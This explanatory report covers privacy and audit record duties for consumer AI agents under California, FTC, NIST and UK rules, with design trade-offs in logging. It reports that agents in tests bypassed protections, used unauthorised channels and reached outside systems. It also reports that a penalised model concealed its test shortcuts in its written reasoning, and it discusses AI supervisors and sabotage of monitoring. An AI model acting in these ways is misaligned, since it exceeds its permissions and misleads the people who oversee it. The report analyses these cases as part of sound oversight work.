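Since January 2026, California has required businesses covered by its privacy statute to carry out a risk assessment before they start certain kinds of processing, including selling personal data and processing sensitive data. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. The assessment describes the purpose, the data, the benefits, the risks to consumers and the safeguards. The business must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

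The business must keep each assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer. It must send summary information to the California Privacy Protection Agency, starting in April 2028, and hand over the full assessment if the agency or the attorney general asks.

A large agent provider in Los Angeles will almost certainly need an assessment, because its product handles health data and account logins. The assessment records what the company expected its agent to do, so to find out what the agent actually did, the woman has to use her right to see the data the company holds about her. California also requires businesses to keep records of consumers' requests and their own responses for at least 24 months, so she can later prove that she asked.

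#### California's rules on automated decisions (binding law from 1 January 2027)

From 1 January 2027, California businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must tell consumers about it beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology produced a decision about them. Significant decisions are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care.

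The Californian rule is narrower than the Australian one because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which excludes a program that merely advises a careful human. But it is stronger where it applies, because the consumer can find out about her own case, while the Australian rule gives her a general statement in a privacy policy.

The knee agent probably falls outside the Californian rule, because it helps the woman look for a surgeon but doesn't decide whether she gets treatment. The rule would be more likely to cover a system that decided which patients a clinic accepts, although the exemption for records covered by HIPAA might still exclude it.

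#### FTC orders and the Safeguards Rule (binding law)

The FTC has no general rule requiring companies to keep audit trails, but it imposes record-keeping on individual companies after a violation. Its privacy orders often last twenty years and require a company to run a privacy programme, have an outside assessor examine it every two years, and keep records that show compliance. The GoodRx order includes a privacy programme and outside assessments of this kind. Each order binds only the company it names, though others in the same business tend to read it as a hint of what the FTC expects.

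The FTC's Safeguards Rule, issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, requires financial companies outside the banking regulators' supervision to monitor and log what authorised users do and to detect unauthorised access. The rule can extend to companies that process financial data for consumers, so it may well cover an agent provider that links bank accounts. But it protects the security of customer information and does not require the log to state why an agent looked at a particular payment, such as one to a psychologist.

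#### Standards for agent identity (signal of intent)

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes widely used technical standards, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked for views on how organisations should identify agents, control what they can access, and log their actions so that someone can trace each action to the agent and the person responsible. It also started a broader initiative on agent standards that month.

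NIST's standards are normally voluntary for private companies, but they can gain legal weight, for instance when a contract requires them or a regulator treats them as evidence of reasonable security. A common way to identify agents would supply the information missing from the clinic's log, provided that consumer agents used it.

### The UK regulator's enquiries (comparison, signal of intent)

The United Kingdom is outside the three systems, but its regulator, the ICO, is asking similar questions. On 8 October 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents. It had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached external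 systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This is consistent with the regulator's earlier position on responsibility, but it does not yet specify what a provider should log.

The call for evidence followed a two-year review of the companies that build large AI models. Ten of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made or promised changes such as clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. Stan reports that the ICO is monitoring whether they make the changes they promised. The enquiries about agents could lead to similar commitments, formal guidance or no further action.

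### Who must record what, for how long and for whom

| Rule and status | Who keeps the record | What it contains | How long | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 5(2) and 7(1): binding | Controller | Evidence of compliance and of consent | While processing lasts, then only as long as legal duties or claims require (EDPB guidance) | Regulators and courts |
| GDPR Article 30: binding | Controller and processor | A general description of the processing | No fixed period; it must be up to date | Regulators |
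| GDPR right of access after *Pankki S*: binding | Controller | Dates and purposes of access to the person's data | No fixed period | The person concerned |
| AEPD measures: guidance | Organisations that use agents | Data flows, agent identities and what is needed to repeat a decision | Strict limits that the organisation sets | The organisation and its auditors |
| AI Act: binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Regulators, and the companies themselves |
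| APP 1.2: binding; audit trails are guidance | Organisations under the Privacy Act | Reasonable compliance practices; a record of them is optional | No fixed period | The OAIC |
| APP 1.7 to 1.9: binding from 10 December 2026 | Organisations that arrange automated decisions | Kinds of data and decisions, in the privacy policy | While the practice continues | The public |
| Consumer Data Right: binding | Banks and accredited businesses | Consents, withdrawals and data transfers | Six years | Regulators, and customers for many records |
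| Planned Australian AI law: signal of intent | AI developers | Reports of serious incidents | Not yet known | The government |
| HIPAA audit controls: binding | Clinics, health insurers and business associates | Activity in systems that hold health data | No period for logs; six years for required documentation | The organisation and the health department |
| HIPAA accounting: binding | Clinics and health insurers | Disclosures, with large exceptions | Six years | The patient |
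| California risk assessments: binding | Larger businesses with risky processing | Purposes, risks and safeguards | While processing continues or five years, whichever is longer | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |
| California automated decisions: binding from 1 January 2027 | Businesses that automate significant decisions | Advance notice, and an explanation on request | No single period | The consumer |
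| FTC orders: binding on the company named | That company | Compliance records and outside assessments | Set by the order | The FTC |

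## Where agent design conflicts with audit duties

Some of the features that make agents useful also make them hard to audit, even for a provider that wants to keep good records. Six conflicts cause most of the difficulty, and all of them arise in the knee-treatment task.

### Logs are personal data too

The GDPR requires a controller to prove that it complied, and the simplest proof is a log of everything the agent read and did. But that log duplicates the woman's medical records, so the rules on minimisation, access and deletion apply to it too. The AEPD regards logs as both a safeguard and a danger. They deter abuse and let someone trace what happened, but they can also become surveillance of the agent's users, and a company could reuse them for other purposes, such as adjusting a language model.

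For each step, Navaie recommends recording the tool, the data fields exchanged, the purpose and legal ground, the region, any legal mechanism for sending data abroad, the decision to allow or block the step, and the outcome. The table shows what a very detailed log might contain for one step in Madrid, where the agent searches the woman's mailbox for the referral.

| Field | Detailed entry | Does an auditor need it? | Whom it exposes |
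|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 November 2026, 09:14:07 | Yes | The user, slightly |
| User | Her full name and email address | Only a way to link the entry to her | The user |
| Agent | Email sub-agent 3.2, with the model's version | Yes | Nobody |
| Place in the task | Step 3, started by step 2 | Yes | Nobody |
| Instruction | "Sort out my knee treatment" | Yes, to judge the purpose | The user |
| Purpose and legal ground | Find the referral; explicit consent at 09:02 | Yes | The user, slightly |
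| Permission | The access token itself, which opens all her mail | Only what it allowed and when it expired | The user and everyone who writes to her, if someone steals the token |
| Search | "knee", "referral", "joint pain" | Usually | The user |
| Results | Full text of six emails, two of them from her sister about arthritis | Only which emails the agent opened | The user, her sister and her doctor |
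| Recipient | The model supplier, on servers in Ireland | Yes | Nobody |
| Check and outcome | Step allowed; referral found | Yes | Nobody |
| Model's reasoning | "Her sister has arthritis, so this may run in the family" | Sometimes | The user and her sister |

An auditor mostly needs facts about the step, while most of the harm would come from the content. The provider can therefore replace much of the content with references:

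| Field | Leaner entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 November 2026, 09:14:07 |
| User | Code U-58213; a separate system links codes to names |
| Agent and place in the task | Email sub-agent 3.2 and model version; task 4417, step 3, started by step 2 |
| Instruction | Reference I-12; the words are in an encrypted store |
| Purpose and legal ground | Find the referral; consent record C-207 |
| Permission | Grant G-91: read mail, expires at 10:00 |
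| Search | Reference Q-3; the words are in the same encrypted store, for 30 days |
| Results | References to six emails, which stay in her mailbox; health data about the user and one other person |
| Recipient | Model supplier, Ireland |
| Check and outcome | Step allowed; referral found |
| Model's reasoning | Not kept |

The leaner entry still shows that the agent opened six emails to find one referral, which an auditor checking data minimisation would want to know. A thief who stole only this log would learn much less about the woman and her sister.

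The AEPD recommends a similar division between companies. When a component such as a language model serves many tasks, its log should record the origin and type of each request, but not its content. The organisation that uses the agent can then keep any content it needs in separate logs for each kind of processing, each with its own expiry date.

If the woman deletes the emails, the references to them stop working and an auditor can no longer see what the agent read. The provider could store a hash of each email, a short code computed from its text. A hash can confirm that a later copy is identical to the original, but it can't restore the text. Hashing also does little to hide a short search term, because anyone can compute the hash of "knee" and compare it with the stored one.

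Deletion is difficult too, because an auditor wants a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to encrypt each user's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when the provider has to delete the entries. They stay in the log, but nobody can read them.

The leaner log protects the sister's privacy but also makes it harder for her to find out that the agent read her emails. If she asks the provider what data it holds about her, it will not find her name in the log, and the GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra data just to identify people.

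### A decision that nobody can repeat

An auditor who doubts an agent's decision may want to rerun the agent on the same input. An ordinary program would normally give the same result, but a language model may not, because the software usually picks each word or part of a word partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates. The operator can fix the random choices, but tiny rounding differences can still change the output when the server groups requests differently.

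Small differences between runs add up over a long task. If each of 30 steps independently has a 98% chance of coming out the same, the whole run repeats only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Websites also change between runs, so the surgeon's open appointment may be gone.

The AEPD suggests recording the inputs to a decision, the settings that control randomness, and the information passed between intermediate steps, so that an auditor can feed all of it back into the system. The auditor could also use recorded search results instead of live websites, run the choice of surgeon fifty times, and see how often the agent picks the same one. That would show whether the booking was typical, even if no run matched the original exactly.

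Even researchers who publish their work for others to check have trouble documenting their agent tests. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, while four papers on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully specified the software environment, so when two teams get different results from the same model, readers often cannot tell why. The sample is small and one person scored every paper, but a consumer product is unlikely to be better documented than a published experiment.

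Storing everything needed to rerun a decision also conflicts with keeping the log small. To rerun the choice of surgeon faithfully, the auditor needs everything the agent had read by then, possibly including the therapy notes it should not have opened. The auditor also needs the original model, which its supplier may have withdrawn. A provider could keep complete snapshots for a short time, or only for consequential steps such as bookings, but then it has to guess which steps someone will later dispute.

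### An agent that looks like its user

A clinic should be able to tell who opened a patient's record. When an AI agent uses the patient's login or screen, only the patient appears in the log, so she cannot prove that the agent downloaded a prescription.

Some agents are built to look like ordinary human visitors to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that six identified themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser would and connected from home or local internet addresses. Only seven had stable, published labels and address ranges that websites could use to recognise them. The company behind Browser Use, one of the agents surveyed, advertised that the agent could browse "like a human".

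The best remedy is a credential that names both the user and the agent, but few record holders issue one to consumers' agents. Digital signatures are a partial substitute. Staufer and colleagues found only one product that used them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key OpenAI has published. A clinic that checked these signatures could record that ChatGPT Agent had used the patient's login.

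A provider's signature on its agent's requests would not show what the patient had asked for or whether she had consented, and it helps only if the clinic checks it. Signing is also hard to apply to agents that control the patient's screen, because her own browser sends the requests. A provider that signs requests also makes its agent easier to block.

Better identification can also reduce privacy. A patient may not want every website to know that she uses an agent, and the AEPD suggests using one-time tokens to hide users' identities when agents contact outside services. An auditor can then trace a request to a person only with the provider's help. That seems reasonable when an agent searches a surgeon directory, but a clinic needs to know whose record it is opening.

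### A trail split between companies

The provider in Madrid may have to account for everything that happened to the scan report, but its own log covers only some of those events. The clinic has the record of the download, the model supplier may have a log of the text it processed, and the insurer has the claim.

Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem with tools that businesses use to build their own agents. The tool's seller cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Using several specialised agents can make this worse. The UK regulator, the ICO, notes that dividing a job among them might improve accuracy but make it much harder to understand what data the system uses and where it makes decisions.

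Within one provider's network of suppliers, the remedy is fairly straightforward. Each request carries a task number, each company logs its part under that number, and contracts require suppliers to hand over their entries when an auditor asks. Navaie would also link each entry to a register of approved tools, which lists what data each tool receives, which regions it operates in and how long it keeps the data. The task number should differ for each company, and only the provider should be able to match the numbers, because the companies could use a shared number to combine their data about the woman.

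Agents that belong to unrelated companies need something more elaborate, which could be the clause-by-clause records that Kadaboina proposes. The company receiving a request publishes its terms in a machine-readable form, with a hash that identifies the exact version. The agent gives a reason for each decision it records. If it disputes a clause, the company must block the functions that depend on that clause.

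Each record of the agent's response to the terms points to the previous one, and the records of its actions form a second chain. The companies can sign the records so that an auditor can detect later changes. Signatures cannot stop two companies from agreeing to rewrite their shared records, so Kadaboina also lets them store hashes in a ledger that neither controls.

The proposed system would make an agent's records harder to falsify, but it cannot prove that they were true or complete when the agent made them. Kadaboina used formal verification software to check the system's rules, such as the rule that no request goes ahead without a recorded acceptance, but an agent running outside those rules could still act without leaving a record. A small clinic also has little reason to adopt the system.

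Even if every company cooperated, someone would have to decide who may combine their records. The combined records would contain more about the woman's health and finances than any one company's. It is safer for the records to stay with each company and be combined only when she or a regulator asks, though this depends on every company keeping its records for long enough.

### Written reasoning as evidence

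Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reflect what actually led to the action. An auditor who relies on it to learn why an agent opened a record may therefore get the wrong explanation.

Google described evidence of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the rate at which the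 model mentioned its shortcuts stayed about the same.

This experiment was small, used a model that Google did not put in any product, and did not concern personal data. Still, it shows that training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other evidence also suggests caution. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

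Auditors should therefore rely mainly on what the agent did and use its reasoning only as a lead. If they suspect that the therapy notes influenced the choice of surgeon, they can rerun that choice many times with and without the notes. A consistent difference in the results would be better evidence than the model's written reasoning.

Some decisions can be explained more dependably. For example, the gateway in Navaie's design is ordinary software that checks whether each outgoing request fits the declared purpose, whether each data field is necessary and whether the destination is permitted. It then allows the request, removes some fields from it or blocks it, and records which rule it applied. An auditor can verify that decision, although it still depends on the agent having declared the purpose correctly.

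Raza, Radwan and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that explanation methods designed for single predictions work poorly for agents, and propose a standard minimal record for explaining agents' behaviour. A common format would help auditors compare products. But if the record includes the agent's own explanation, as in Kadaboina's proposal, the format does not make that explanation more reliable. No current method can establish with certainty why a large model made a particular choice.

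### Agents that work faster than people can review

Human oversight does little if reviewers don't have time for it. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 in an hour, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need six hours to check them. The AEPD stresses that reviewers need enough time for each decision, along with the training, information and authority to change the outcome.

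People can concentrate on the steps that matter most. The AEPD recommends human approval before an agent takes irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, or unusual ones, such as opening a database outside its normal work. It also recommends automatic limits that interrupt a run. For example, the software could stop the knee agent once it had opened fifty emails, whatever they contained. Navaie suggests measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers reverse a decision. If reviewers almost never reverse one, either the agent is very reliable or they have stopped paying attention.

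Companies increasingly use other AI systems to monitor their agents. The AEPD suggests having agents monitor other agents, and AISI says it is typical for one advanced agent to review another's actions and reasoning. The ICO says it is unclear whether organisations can monitor a growing number of agents themselves, so they may need supervisor agents.

A supervisor agent can read every log entry, but it introduces problems of its own:

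- It needs access to the same health data, so there may be another company and another set of logs to account for.
- If it runs on the same model as the agent it supervises, it may make the same mistakes.
- If it relies on written reasoning, it can miss whatever the other agent leaves out.
- Somebody has to check the supervisor too.

AI supervision can still be better than the available alternative. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check caught far more of them than the human testers did. An agent might also interfere with its supervisor, but Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a supervisor would detect an agent reading one medical record too many. Such a mistake looks like ordinary work, so the supervisor would need information about what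 the task required to detect it.

### What providers disclose to users

Users get much less information than an audit would require. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 10 of the 30 agents showed a detailed record of their actions along with their reasoning. Another six showed a summary of their reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, it was unclear from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

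External checks were also rare. The survey found no information about external testing for 23 agents and no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25. These figures concern safety in general, so they are only indirect evidence about privacy.

The survey relied on public information, and its authors did not test the agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A company with a blank entry may therefore have good records that it does not publish. The survey, which appears to be the latest edition, describes the market on 31 December 2025, before OpenAI launched dots and Anthropic launched Claude Duet.

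OpenAI and Anthropic let users download their ChatGPT and Claude conversations, and both companies offer audit logs to large business customers. A downloaded conversation can help the woman reconstruct what happened, but it isn't an access log. To check what the agent did with her records, she would need a list of every record it opened and everyone who received data from the agent, including through sub-agents whose work she never saw.

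Providers have sometimes reduced how much of a model's reasoning they show. *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, is about Gemini's detailed reasoning disappearing from AI Studio, the company's tool for developers. Someone who appears to work for Google replied that the company had already removed the full text from its API and was working on better summaries. They could also imagine the full text becoming "a critical requirement" as systems grow more complex and people need to trace what they do. Losing the reasoning matters less to an auditor than losing the record of tool calls would, because reasoning is unreliable evidence. But a summary adds another layer of interpretation, which an auditor cannot check without the original.

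### Poor implementation or inherent in autonomy?

The AEPD blames unrepeatable behaviour on poor control. It considers that a controller can make an agent more predictable by managing its sources, software versions and memory. The controller can also fix the main stages of a task in advance. For example, a law firm could set the steps of a court case and let the agent work out how to carry out each one.

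The ICO puts more weight on the loss of control, saying that as agents gain freedom, the organisations that develop and deploy them no longer fully control their behaviour. Those organisations still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept.

The AEPD's view fits the problems of identification and divided records well. An agent does not need to pose as an ordinary browser to be autonomous, and OpenAI has shown that a provider can sign its requests. These problems remain mostly because companies do not cooperate and lack a reason to. Unreliable reasoning is harder to fix, but it is a limitation of current models and would affect even a model that made only one decision.

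Speed is closer to an inherent problem. An agent would save little time if a person checked every step, so any useful agent will do some things that nobody reviews as they happen. Unpredictability is also partly inherent, because each stage the provider fixes in advance reduces the agent's freedom.

How useful an agent remains when its provider restricts it to fixed stages depends on the task. Arranging knee treatment divides into finding the referral, getting the scan report, booking a specialist and filing the claim. A provider could fix those four stages and limit the data available in each, with little loss to the patient. The provider cannot do this for an always-on agent that looks through a person's accounts for ways to help, because nobody knows the stages in advance.

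The provider chooses how much freedom to give its agent, so it cannot use that freedom as an excuse for having no records. If the provider cannot yet account for what an always-on agent does with medical files, it can keep the agent out of them until the user gives the agent a specific task.
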